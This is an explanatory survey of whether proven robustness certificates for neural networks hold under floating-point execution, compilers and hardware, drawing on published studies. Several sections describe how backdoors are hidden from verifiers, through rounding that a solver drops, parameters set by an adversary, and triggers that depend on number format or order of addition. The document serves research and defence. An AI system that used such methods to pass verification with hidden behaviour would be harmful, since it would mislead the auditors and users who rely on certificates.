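# Do properties proven about a neural network survive floating point, compilers and faulty hardware?

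## What does a proof about a neural network say, and about which object?

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove statements about a trained network for every input in a given set, not only for the inputs somebody tested. Interest grew after researchers discovered adversarial examples in the early 2010s. They found that an accurate image classifier will often change its answer when someone alters the picture by an amount too small to see. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on one family of provable networks, points out that testing gives no guarantee about the alterations nobody tried. A proof can give that guarantee, which matters for networks meant for aircraft or cars.

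A proof about a neural network concerns a mathematical function on real numbers. The answer a user receives comes from a program that rounds after nearly every operation. A compiler may have reordered those operations, and the chip that runs them may occasionally miscalculate. Whether the proven property also holds for the program on that chip is a separate question, partly mathematical and partly empirical.

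### Margin, robustness and verifier

In verification, a classifier network is a function f that takes n numbers, such as the pixels of an image, and returns m scores, one for each class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. Each layer of the network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases and applies a simple function to every entry of the result. This function is usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training sets the weights and biases, which are called the network's parameters.

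The *margin* is the amount by which the score of the predicted class c exceeds that of a competing class j:

m_j(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x)

A network is *robust* at an input x, within a distance ε, if every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε receives the same class as x. The distance is usually either the largest change in any one input number or the Euclidean length of the change. The prediction stays the same as long as every margin stays positive, so a proof of robustness shows that no margin reaches zero anywhere in the ball of radius ε around x. The proof does not show that the prediction is correct. As Brau and colleagues put it, a model that is confidently wrong at x remains confidently wrong throughout the neighbourhood.

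A *verifier* is a program that tries to prove that a network has a stated property for every input in a given set. Its answer is "holds", "fails" (ideally with a counterexample) or "cannot tell". A "holds" answer is called a *certificate*. A verifier is *sound* if it certifies only properties that hold, and *complete* if it certifies every property that holds. Either is trivial to achieve alone, since a program that always answers "cannot tell" is sound and one that always answers "holds" is complete.

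In most of the literature, both words refer to the *real-arithmetic network*, meaning f computed without rounding. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call soundness for this network theoretical, and distinguish it from practical soundness, which concerns every output that the deployed network can produce.

### Three routes to a certificate

A network with one input x and two classes is enough to show how verifiers work. Class A always scores 1 and class B scores 2·max(0, x), so the margin of A over B is 1 − 2·max(0, x). The property to prove is that A scores higher than B for every x between −0.1 and 0.4.

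A constraint solver searches for a counterexample. The verifier writes the network as a system of equations and inequalities, adds the permitted range of inputs and the condition that the margin is zero or less, and checks whether any numbers satisfy the whole system. A ReLU is linear on either side of zero, so it splits the problem into two linear cases. For x ≤ 0 the margin is 1. For x > 0 it is 1 − 2x, which reaches zero only at x = 0.5, outside the range, so no counterexample exists and the property holds. The method is complete in principle, but k ReLUs can produce up to 2^k cases. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, and the known complete methods take exponential time in the worst case.

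Bound propagation pushes the whole set of inputs through the network and keeps a lower and an upper bound for each intermediate value. If x lies between −0.1 and 0.4, then max(0, x) lies between 0 and 0.4, twice that lies between 0 and 0.8, and the margin lies between 0.2 and 1. The margin cannot reach zero, so the property holds. The bounds are exact here, but in larger networks they are usually too wide, because interval arithmetic treats two occurrences of one variable as unrelated. For x between 0 and 1, it bounds x − x by −1 and 1, although the value is always 0. The slack accumulates over the layers until the verifier can no longer prove properties that hold. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) mentions "stupid mistakes due to severe overapproximations" but adds that the approach works well in practice. Better verifiers track linear relations between the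 values. Many also branch when the bounds are too loose, splitting the input range or a ReLU into cases and bounding each case again, which can make the method complete.

Lipschitz-based certification needs only one number about the network as a whole. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. If L is such a constant for the margin, then the margin cannot vanish within distance ε of x as long as

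m(x) > L·ε

which is the form in which Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, states the check. In the example the range has its centre at 0.15 and a radius of 0.25. The margin at the centre is 0.7 and its steepest slope is 2, so the check compares 0.7 with 0.5 and passes. The cost is one ordinary run of the network and a comparison.

A useful L is hard to find. The constant of a linear layer is the largest factor by which its matrix can stretch a vector, the constant of a ReLU is 1, and the product of the constants of all layers bounds the constant of the whole network. If L is this product, with distances between inputs and between score vectors both Euclidean, the margin can fall by at most √2·L per unit of distance from the input, so the certified radius is m(x)/(√2·L). For an ordinarily trained network, the product tends to be far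 too large, which makes the radius far too small. Designers therefore build networks in which no layer has a constant above 1 and train them to produce large margins.

### What verifiers prove today

Robustness is the most common property, but *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) also describes properties that must hold for every possible input, and domain-specific rules that come from the engineers of the surrounding system. The oldest benchmark, ACAS Xu, uses rules of this kind. Its networks take five measurements of an aircraft and an intruder, such as distance, angles and speeds, and choose one of five advisories. One rule is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. The verifier receives this rule as an interval for each input and a condition on the outputs.

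The best picture of the present state comes from an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, ran thirteen tools on thirty benchmarks with 3,618 instances, an instance being one network, one property and a time limit. The year before, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, had eight teams and 25 benchmarks. The winner in both years was α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with branching on a graphics processor. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, 1,982 of them by proof and the rest by counterexample. Some of its results:

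| Benchmark | Parameters | Instances | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision-avoidance rules | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| safeNLP, sentence classification | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
| CIFAR-100, image robustness | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| VGG-16, image robustness | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers, image robustness | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |

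The progress is clearest on ACAS Xu. When it was introduced, checking a single property took anywhere from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. Three tools now settle all 186 instances within a limit of 116 seconds per instance.

Parameter counts are an imperfect guide to difficulty, which depends at least as much on how many inputs may vary and by how much. The VGG-16 properties range from a change in a single pixel to a change in all 150,528 input values. Five tools completely solved another benchmark with networks of up to 67 million parameters, but those networks have only two inputs and mostly zero weights. The CIFAR-100 benchmark excludes images that a simple method could already verify, so 127 out of 200 understates how often a proof succeeds on an ordinary image. A less selective figure comes from a convolutional network trained with certification in mind for CIFAR-10, a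 set of small photographs in ten classes. The network classifies 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN certifies 66.0% as both correct and robust to a change of 2/255 in every pixel value. The tool reached its time limit of 1,000 seconds per image on another 6.6%.

Lipschitz-based certification works on much larger networks if they are designed for it. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained a network with two billion parameters on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. It classifies 57.0% of the test images correctly and certifies 41.2% as correct and robust within a Euclidean distance of 36/255. For another LipNeXt model, trained for distance 1, the figures are 41.0% and 22.4%. The architecture avoids attention, the operation at the core of language models, because attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer, a network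 built around attention, that has been certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional models. In safeNLP, the competition's language benchmark, a language model first turns each sentence into a vector, and the proof covers only the small classifier that takes the vector as input.

A verifier can be unsound even if its algorithm has been proven sound, because the program that implements the algorithm can have bugs. The organisers counted 94 incorrect results from the tool NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN. They counted none from Vibecheck, which came second and which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. These counts include only the errors that the benchmarks can expose. A tool called ACT reported a proof for all 200 vision-transformer instances, 77 more than the winner. The makers of that benchmark had filtered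 out most images for which an attack succeeds, and they warn that it may not reveal unsoundness. ACT also had ten incorrect results on other benchmarks, so its 200 reported proofs are hard to trust.

### When the margin is zero

If x in the small network can range up to 0.5 instead of 0.4, the interval bounds on the margin become 0 and 1. The constraint solver finds x = 0.5, where both classes score exactly 1. The Lipschitz check, with centre 0.2 and radius 0.3, compares 0.6 with 0.6 and fails. Conventions differ on whether a tie counts as a violation. Szász and colleagues require a margin of at least zero, while Murray requires a strictly positive one. On a computer, rounding is a bigger problem than the choice of convention, because each score in a network of realistic size comes from a long series of rounded operations, and where the exact margin is zero, the last rounding can decide the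 class.

A *floating-point* number has the form s·2^e. The significand s holds the leading binary digits and the exponent e fixes the scale. Single precision, the usual format of the machine-learning libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow, stores 23 digits of the significand and uses 8 bits for the exponent. Double precision has 52 and 11. The leading digit of a normal number is always 1 and needs no storage, so the effective precision p is 24 and 53 digits. A result that needs more digits than that has to move to a neighbouring number that the format can hold. The *unit roundoff* u = 2^−p is the largest relative error that rounding one operation to the nearest number can introduce:

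computed result = exact result × (1 + δ), with |δ| ≤ u

This holds as long as the result is neither too large for the format nor extremely close to zero.

| Format | Effective digits p | Unit roundoff u |
|---|---|---|
| Double precision (float64) | 53 | about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Single precision (float32) | 24 | about 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Half precision (float16) | 11 | about 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| bfloat16 | 8 | about 3.9 × 10⁻³ |

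These errors are negligible for one operation but may not be for a series of operations. For example, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 equals 1, but single precision gives 0. The number 2^24 + 1, or 16,777,217, needs 25 binary digits, one more than single precision holds, so it rounds to 16,777,216 before the subtraction. Double precision has room for the extra digit and gives 1. In single precision, the relative error of the addition was within the unit roundoff, but the subtraction removed the large number and left an error as large as the correct answer.

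Floating-point addition is not associative, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the terms. In single precision, evaluated from left to right, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0, but 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 gives 1. Every layer of a network computes sums of many terms, and these have no single floating-point value until the order is fixed.

Rounding can change which class a network predicts. Suppose that class A scores 0.3 and class B scores 0.1 + 0.2. In exact arithmetic, the margin between them is zero. But none of these decimals has an exact binary form, and in double precision the sum comes out slightly above the stored 0.3, so B wins. In single precision, with rounding after each step, the two scores are equal.

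### From the theorem to the chip

Several distinct objects therefore lie between a theorem and the answer that a user sees.

1. The real-arithmetic network f, the function that the theorem describes.
2. The exported file. Verifiers usually read a network in a format called ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), so what they analyse is a translation of the original.
3. The floating-point program, which fixes the number format and the rounding. If the format is shorter than the one in the file, the weights change too.
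4. The compiled kernels. A kernel is a routine that carries out one operation of the network on a particular chip. Software may choose among several algorithms for the same operation, or fuse neighbouring layers into one, and either choice can change the order of the arithmetic.
5. The chip, which executes the kernels. Parallel units may add up their partial sums in a different order on each run, and in rare cases the hardware returns a wrong result without any error signal, which engineers call silent data corruption.

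Cordeiro and colleagues call the difference between the verified file and the running program the implementation gap. They write that most publications implicitly assume that a guarantee about the file extends to the original network. But the conversion from network to file is largely manual, nobody verifies it, and the file format has no formal semantics. The format's documentation describes convolution, the basic operation of image networks, in a single sentence that doesn't specify the order of operations, so two programs can both follow the file and still give results that differ in the last digits.

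The verifier is also a numerical program, so its own arithmetic can introduce rounding errors. Murray distinguishes these errors in computing the certificate from rounding errors in executing the network. Exact arithmetic in the verifier removes the errors in the certificate but not those in the network's execution, because the result is a correct proof about the real-arithmetic network. Szász and colleagues observe that most methods treat floating point only as an obstacle to producing that proof.

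This mismatch arises in the competition every year because a proof usually concerns the real-arithmetic network, while the organisers check a counterexample by running the network on it. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the property only within a numerical tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both answers could count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, Ladner and colleagues run each submitted input through one fixed version of a standard program, ONNX Runtime, on an ordinary processor. A counterexample counts against another tool's proof only if the output violates the property exactly. If the output violates it only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool that found the counterexample keeps its points and the proof stands. The organisers call the rule a compromise. It makes the verdicts reproducible, but for inputs very close to the boundary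 it "cannot provide an implementation-independent notion of validity".

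## Can rounding make a robustness certificate false?

Rounding can make a certificate false in two places, the verifier's calculation and the network's execution. Let μ be the smallest margin that the real-arithmetic network has anywhere in the ball around an input. A verifier computes a lower bound b on μ and issues a certificate if b is positive. Rounding in the verifier's calculation can make b positive when μ is negative, and the certificate is then false even for the real-arithmetic network. Rounding in the network's execution can make the certificate false for the deployed program even if the verifier calculated correctly. This happens when μ is positive but smaller than the program's rounding errors, and these errors turn the margin negative for some input in the ball.

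The distance between b and μ matters in both cases. A complete verifier has to issue a certificate whenever μ is positive, however small it is, whereas an incomplete one usually computes a b well below μ. If this gap is wide enough, it may protect against rounding, though nobody designed it for that purpose.

### Inputs at the edge of a certificate

Jia and Rinard (2020) argue in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that complete verifiers are likely to issue false certificates. The smallest margin μ changes continuously as the centre of the ball moves. If μ is positive for one input and negative for another, it passes through every value in between, including positive values far smaller than any rounding error. A complete verifier must certify those inputs too, even though the floating-point program could assign different classes within the ball. Because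 inputs on a computer come in discrete steps, the argument doesn't prove that false certificates exist, so Jia and Rinard searched for examples.

They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier that encodes the network as a mixed-integer linear program, a system of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, and passes it to Gurobi, a commercial solver. The networks were small convolutional classifiers for CIFAR-10 and for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. For each dataset, they took 32 test images that MIPVerify certifies and adjusted the brightness of each until the verifier could only just certify it. They then searched within the permitted distance of each adjusted image for one that the running network classifies differently. PyTorch has several convolution routines that round differently, so they tried five, two on a CPU and three on a GPU.

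They refuted the certificate in 82 of 320 cases, 16 on MNIST and 66 on CIFAR-10. Every routine failed at least once on each dataset. The worst routine produced counterexamples in 32 of its 64 cases. It is based on Winograd's algorithm, which runs faster but has larger rounding errors. Whether a certificate held therefore depended on which routine PyTorch used, and the certificate does not specify one.

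The experiment does not cleanly separate rounding in the network's execution from rounding in Gurobi, which also computes in floating point. But the network's execution clearly contributed. When Jia and Rinard changed a single pixel by a millionth or less, the network's scores moved up and down irregularly, although no ReLU switched between active and inactive. In real arithmetic, the scores would have changed linearly over such a small interval, so the irregularity came from rounding.

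CROWN, an incomplete verifier that uses bound propagation and a forerunner of the competition winner α,β-CROWN, did better. It certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the images with adjusted brightness. Its bounds were too loose to certify any of the doubtful cases. Jia and Rinard had to build their own network to get a false certificate from CROWN. They relied on a shortcut that many verifiers take, which is to merge two layers into one when the ReLUs between them are always active. The merged layer computes the same function in real arithmetic but rounds differently from the two layers that actually run. CROWN certified a network whose predicted class depended on that difference, and Jia and Rinard could refute the certificate with all five routines.

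### A backdoor that the solver's rounding hides

The margins in Jia and Rinard's experiments were tiny, but *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) showed that verified and actual behaviour can also be far apart. The paper's network adds a very large number, its negative and a small signal. The signal survives only if the two large numbers cancel first. Otherwise it is lost to rounding, just as 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 loses the 1 in single precision. The network uses double precision, so its numbers are larger.

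The deployed program adds the terms in the order that preserves the signal. In a solver, many heuristics, often proprietary, determine the order, and the signal was lost there. The verifier therefore analysed a network in which the signal was always zero. Murray groups this work with failures of the network's execution, but in this design the network computes the right answer and the error is in the verifier's arithmetic. The certificate is false even for the network in exact real arithmetic.

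Zombori and colleagues ran MIPVerify with three solvers, Gurobi, CPLEX and the open-source GLPK, on 8,500 versions of a small two-class network. Every version had a counterexample, but MIPVerify reported none with any of the solvers. They also tested a disguised design without conspicuously large weights. With the smallest hidden constant they tried, MIPVerify was wrong about between 92% and 99% of these networks with all three solvers, and with larger constants it was wrong about all of them.

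The signal works as a switch, so the damage need not be proportional to the rounding error. The researchers attached the switch to an MNIST classifier as a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition its maker chose. The condition was a slightly bright pixel in the top left corner, where every MNIST image is black. The extended network still passed verification, although the maker could trigger any behaviour with that pixel.

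Zombori and colleagues also found a simple defence. Changing all the weights very slightly stops the large numbers from cancelling. They offer this only as a defence against their own design and conjecture that other numerical attacks are possible, since an attacker could exploit any fixed order of addition in a similar way. Two members of the group later helped build backdoors triggered by the execution environment rather than by the input.

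### Certified radii that come out too large

For a linear classifier, which decides by the sign of w·x + b, the exact distance from an input x to the decision boundary has a simple formula:

R = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖

The certificate has no slack, because the class changes immediately beyond R. A computer has to round R, and about half the time the rounded value is slightly too large. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, searched for misclassified inputs inside the computed radius and counted successes under two criteria. Under the weak criterion, they measured the distance between the original and misclassified inputs in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so the measured distance could itself be slightly too small. Under the strong criterion, a guaranteed upper limit on the exact distance had to lie within the computed radius.

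| Classifier | Weak criterion | Strong criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers with up to 100 inputs | about 50% | about 5% |
| 45 linear classifiers, one for each pair of MNIST digits | up to 23.24% | up to 0.16% |
| Toy neural network, verifier β-CROWN | 53 of 2,078 | not tested |
| Ordinary small neural network, mixed-integer solver | 1,531 of 9,671 | not tested |

The difference between the columns is large. Most of the successes on linear classifiers depend on a rounded distance, so a strict reader would not count them as false certificates. The certified radii are also only slightly too large. In one MNIST example, with pixel values from 0 to 255, the certified radius was 333.6087764918925 and the misclassified image was at a distance of 333.6087764918924.

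For neural networks, Jin and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, first finding a misclassified image and then running the verifier on a ball that reached exactly as far as that image. The mixed-integer solver wrongly certified the ball in 15.8% of cases on an ordinarily trained network. These certificates are more natural than Jia and Rinard's because they concern unmodified test images. But each radius was chosen to end at a known counterexample, so 15.8% is not the chance that a certificate is false at a radius fixed in advance.

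Jin and colleagues propose repairing the verifier's calculation with interval arithmetic that rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, and reporting the lower limit of the radius. On the random linear classifiers, this reduced the success rate to zero under both criteria. Subtracting a small constant from every radius would be simpler but is not safe in general, because the size of the error depends on the data and the model. They constructed a linear classifier whose computed radius was off by up to about 1,000 when the input values were very large.

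### Randomized smoothing and a disputed attack

*Randomized smoothing* certifies by averaging over noise. It takes any classifier, called the base classifier, adds random Gaussian noise to the input many times, and returns the class that wins most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if a class wins with probability p > 1/2 under noise of standard deviation σ, then the same class keeps winning for every input within the Euclidean distance

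R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, for example, R is about 1.16. Nobody can compute p exactly for a realistic network. Practitioners estimate it, often from 100,000 noisy copies of the input, and use a lower confidence limit that is too high with a probability of at most 0.001.

Jin and colleagues reported that they could attack these certificates as well, on up to 21.11% of the certified images in one setting. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, could not reproduce this result and suggest two statistical explanations for it. The certificate concerns the class that would win when averaging over all possible noise, so to refute it, an attacker has to show with statistical confidence that another class wins at the nearby input. Jin and colleagues appear from their description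 to have taken the majority among the sampled copies, which can be wrong by chance near a tie. They also tried 1,000 candidates for each image, and with that many random votes, one may well go the wrong way without any rounding error.

The original figures fit this explanation. The 21.11% rate comes from votes over only 100 noisy copies. With 10,000 copies it falls to 4.79%, and it falls at all four noise levels that Jin and colleagues tried. A larger sample makes the vote less random, but there is no obvious reason for it to reduce rounding errors. Jin and colleagues say they did not study how their success rate relates to the method's permitted failure probability. Their attack may still have found some real failures, but the 21.11% rate is weak evidence for them.

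Voráček and Hein nevertheless showed that rounding can break randomized smoothing, by a different mechanism. When a computer adds noise to a number, it drops some of the last digits, so a given starting value can produce only some floating-point numbers. The noisy value therefore contains information about the starting value. The theorem relies on the noisy versions of two nearby images overlapping heavily, but in floating point they may hardly overlap. For a typical CIFAR-10 image, there is another image that differs by at most 2/255 in each colour value, yet the probability that a noisy version of the first could also have come from the second is only about 2 × 10⁻⁷.

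A base classifier that responds to this trace can vote almost unanimously for one class at a chosen image, while an image right next to it gets a different majority. In the simplest example, where the input is a single number, the standard procedure certifies a radius of 1.26, although a point at a distance of 0.82 receives the other class. Voráček and Hein then built a classifier for 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, grouped into two classes. Randomized smoothing certifies all of these images at radius 3, but each has a counterexample within distance 1. These gaps are far larger than a rounding error. The rounding occurs in both the smoothed classifier and the calculation that certifies it, because both involve adding the noise.

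Their repair removes the floating-point addition. The smoothed classifier instead rounds every noisy pixel to a grid with the same spacing as ordinary pixel values. The theorem still holds because it assumes nothing about the base classifier, and the rounding step can count as part of that classifier. For the same reason, rounding inside the network doesn't invalidate the certificate as long as the network's answer depends only on the noisy image. Each noisy pixel has a limited number of possible values, so a program can draw it directly from a table of probabilities computed in advance with enough precision. The only remaining assumption is a source of fair random bits.

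The repair adds little computing time when the program reuses the same noise for all images. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image then took 9.87 seconds instead of 9.82, but it took 31.70 seconds when the program drew fresh noise for each image. In the main comparison on an ordinary network architecture, the share of images certified at a given radius changed by at most 0.4 percentage points. Voráček and Hein found no substantial difference on any ordinary model they tested. In the one-number example, the repair reduced the certified radius from 1.26 to 0.6, which is correct.

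### A certifier that computes exactly

Voráček and Hein expected rounding to matter little in Lipschitz-based certification, because the networks' small Lipschitz constants should keep an error of about 10⁻⁸ in one layer from growing much in the next. Nobody had tested this when Murray began studying the question in 2026.

He chose a certifier that he had published with Tobler and Syeda in 2025. It computes in exact rational arithmetic, and a computer-checked proof shows that it is sound for the real-arithmetic network, so any false certificate must come from the network's execution. The certifier is also far from complete, because its Lipschitz constant usually overestimates how fast the margin can fall. It was possible that this overestimate would offset all the rounding error.

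Murray found counterexamples to robustness certificates for three ordinarily trained single-precision networks, for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing), by searching near their decision boundaries. He stopped after 30 counterexamples for each network and confirmed every one in exact arithmetic. But the certified radii were only about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶, while the standard radii for these networks lie between 0.141 and 0.3.

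A user would more likely ask whether any certified test image has a counterexample at the standard radius. Murray searched for one among images with ordinary 8-bit pixel values and found none on any of the three networks. The reason follows from the certifier's check, m(x) > L·ε. Let s be the slack with which x passes the check, and let c be the amount by which L·ε overestimates the real fall of the margin between x and a nearby image x′. If e(x) and e(x′) are the rounding errors in the two margins, the executed margin at x′ is at least s + c − e(x) − e(x′). A counterexample therefore requires

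e(x) + e(x′) ≥ s + c

For ordinarily trained networks in single precision, the left side is tiny and most test images pass the check with plenty of slack.

However, the check does not examine the left side. Murray showed this by assuming an adversary who sets the network's parameters. He inserted large constants whose effects cancel in real arithmetic, apart from a small influence on which ReLUs are active. The Lipschitz constant L does not depend on them, so it stays the same and s and c hardly change. But in floating point, adding a small signal to such a large constant loses the signal's finer digits, because single-precision numbers just below one million are 1/16 apart. The rounding errors in the network's outputs grew by about six orders of magnitude.

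| Network | Standard radius | Certificates refuted, ordinary training | Certificates refuted, adversary sets the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0 | 24 (0.25%) |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 0 | 204 (2.5%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 0 | 370 (7.9%) |

The alterations reduce accuracy only slightly. The MNIST network classifies 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before, and the certifier still certifies 9,549 of the 10,000 images. The other two networks lose less than two percentage points. Murray's search can miss counterexamples, so the figures in the last column are lower bounds, and the zeros do not prove that no counterexamples exist.

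### Are the errors too small to matter?

Robustness certificates probably hold for ordinarily trained networks run in single precision, at the radii people care about. Murray's counterexamples on such networks need radii around a millionth. Jia and Rinard had to adjust the brightness of their images until the certificate was about to fail, and Jin and colleagues chose each neural-network radius to fit a known counterexample. Replacing unsound smoothing certificates with sound ones hardly changed the results on ordinary models.

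This conclusion depends on the number format. When Murray ran the same three networks in half precision, he found counterexamples at radii from about 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³. Part of the increase comes from rounding the weights to the shorter format. The larger of these radii exceed the smallest possible change to an 8-bit image, one step in one pixel, which has a length of about 4 × 10⁻³. They are still far below the standard radii, but by a much smaller factor than in single precision. Double precision reduces the problem but does not remove it, since he still found counterexamples at radii between 10⁻¹⁶ and 5 × 10⁻¹⁵.

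The risk depends even more on who made the network. If the maker and the user are the same person, the adversarial cases have little practical importance. But certificates are especially useful when the user does not trust the maker. Jia and Rinard describe a company that uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from outside. Zombori and colleagues consider an authority that certifies AI systems before their use. Voráček and Hein draw a comparison with the diesel scandal, in which cars detected laboratory tests and produced lower emissions during them. A manufacturer could similarly obtain false certificates for a test set that it knows in advance. In all these settings, the party that benefits from a false certificate also supplies the weights, so results on ordinarily trained networks are weak evidence about the risk.

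No fixed safety margin is enough for every network. The common suggestion of verifying a slightly larger radius than the one claimed, such as 0.1 for a claim of 0.09999, would remove many of the counterexamples on ordinary networks. But in Voráček and Hein's construction, the certified radius is 3 and the counterexamples lie within 1. Using a larger Lipschitz constant does not solve the problem either. Rounding can change a network's output by a fixed amount even if two inputs are almost identical, so the ratio of output change to input change has no useful upper limit. Restricting the certificate to real 8-bit images also fails, because both images in each of Murray's pairs at the standard radii are of this kind.

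A sound certificate for the deployed program therefore needs a bound on that network's rounding errors. Murray's method subtracts such a bound from the margin. It rejects every certificate he had refuted, and it certifies nothing on the three altered networks at the standard radii.

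## Does a sound verifier cover the environment in which the network runs?

A network's rounding errors depend on how and where it runs, as well as on its weights and input. The same network can therefore give slightly different results for the same input on another chip, with another software library, or when a server is processing other people's requests at the same time. Szász and colleagues use the term *deployment environment* for everything that determines the result, including the number format, the order of operations, the libraries and the hardware. They argue that verification must account for this environment, and that no verifier they know of does.

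### Two verification problems

Let x* be the original input and f(x) the list of margins between the class predicted at x* and every other class. For the deployed program, Szász and colleagues replace f(x) with r(x; E), the set of lists of margins that the program can produce for x in environment E.

| | Theoretical problem | Deployed problem |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | every x within distance ε of x* | every such x that the number format can represent |
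| Result for one input | one list of margins, f(x) | a set of possible lists, r(x; E) |
| Statement to prove | f(x) ≥ 0 for all these x | z ≥ 0 for all these x and every z in r(x; E) |

The deployed problem uses a set of results because many environments are partly random and can give different results for the same input. The result of an order of addition that occurs once in a million runs belongs to r(x; E), just as the result of the usual order does. Theoretical soundness concerns the first statement and practical soundness the second.

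Neither statement implies the other. A small positive margin can turn negative in the deployed network, and a slightly negative one can round to zero, which counts as a pass under this definition. Practical completeness is easy to achieve. A program can attack the deployed network and return "holds" whenever the attack fails. This certifies every property that holds, but also some that don't.

### Interval bounds follow one order

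Rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up makes interval bounds theoretically sound, but this isn't enough for the deployed program, as a sum of three numbers shows.

A verifier whose interval allows only for rounding errors in its own order of addition can miss the result of a program that adds in a different order. For example, a verifier that computes 1 + 1 + 2^24 from left to right in single precision gets 2 and then 16,777,218. Both steps are exact, so its interval contains only the correct sum. The single-precision numbers just above 2^24 are 2 apart, so a program that starts with 2^24 loses each 1 to rounding and returns 16,777,216, which lies outside the verifier's interval.

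Every layer of a network contains sums, so Szász and colleagues prove their results for sums alone. The verifier's interval contains the exact sum, whatever order the verifier adds in. It also contains the result of a program that adds in the same order, because at each step the program's rounded result lies between the lower bound rounded down and the upper bound rounded up. A verifier can therefore cover all orders if it uses the orders that produce the smallest and largest results. But if the environment allows every order, then under any fixed rounding mode there are numbers and an order for which the interval misses a possible result.

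No simple rule identifies which order of addition gives the smallest or largest result. Adding the largest number first does not always give the smallest result. With 2^24 and three copies of 1.25, it gives 16,777,222, while adding the small numbers first gives 16,777,220. More elaborate verifiers that track linear relations between values, such as CROWN, have the same problem because they use ordinary interval arithmetic when they add constants. Szász and colleagues also prove the negative result for a family of tools that widen their intervals at every step to allow for rounding.

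They also claim that practical soundness is much harder to compute, but they have not proved this. They conjecture that finding the order with the smallest or largest result is NP-hard, and support this with a 2000 theorem by Kao and Wang about a similar task, finding the order with the smallest worst-case error.

Even if the conjecture is true, a verifier may not need the extreme orders. A standard result of numerical analysis bounds the error of a sum of n numbers for all orders at once:

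|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ (n − 1)·u·(|x₁| + … + |xₙ|)

where u is the unit roundoff. For 1 + 1 + 2^24 the bound is just over 2, and the program's error was 2. A verifier can calculate this bound quickly, although for long sums it is usually far larger than the real error. The hardness conjecture therefore concerns exact answers. It doesn't rule out a practically sound verifier that is incomplete.

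### Networks that change with the environment

To test existing tools, Szász and colleagues took an MNIST classifier trained to withstand changes of up to 0.1 in every pixel. They built five versions, each with a backdoor that responds to the environment instead of the input and, when active, shifts every answer to a different class. Two versions respond to the number format. One classifies 98.11% of test images correctly in double precision and 0.11% in single precision, and the other does the reverse. The 0.11% are images that the original network got wrong and the shift happens to correct.

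The other three versions behave differently depending on the order in which numbers are added. The researchers ran them in eight environments, each combining a software library (PyTorch or Flux), a CPU or a GPU, and batches of one or ten images. In one case, changing only the batch size from one to ten raised accuracy from 0.11% to 98.11% with the same network, library and GPU.

They then ran eight verifiers in ten configurations on the first 100 test images. A configuration missed the backdoor if it certified any of the images.

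| Backdoor responds to | Environments in which it was active | Configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | 1 of 2 | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easiest to detect | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

The failures were large. Most of the tools certified 97 of the 100 images, exactly as they did for the original network.

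The successes are weak evidence that the verifiers cover the environment. The easiest network also misbehaves in exact arithmetic, so any theoretically sound verifier must reject it, whatever environment the verifier assumes. Szász and colleagues attribute the four successes on the harder network to luck. These tools use wider intervals, and some may add numbers in a different order from the one the backdoor was designed for.

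Some of the failures also need qualification. The hardest network never misbehaved in any of the eight environments. Szász and colleagues reply that nobody can list all the orders a complex environment allows, so a sound verifier must account for them all. This follows from their definition, but the result shows a gap in the proof, not a failure in use. The number-format backdoor did work in use, but each verifier received the version that misbehaves in the format the verifier was not using, so the experiment does not show how a verifier would do if it matched the deployed format. The backdoors also rely on conspicuously large weights, and the researchers describe their motivation as theoretical.

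The experiment shows that an attacker can make the deployed program differ from the real-arithmetic network in any way they choose, and that a certificate for one need not apply to the other.

### How much do ordinary environments differ?

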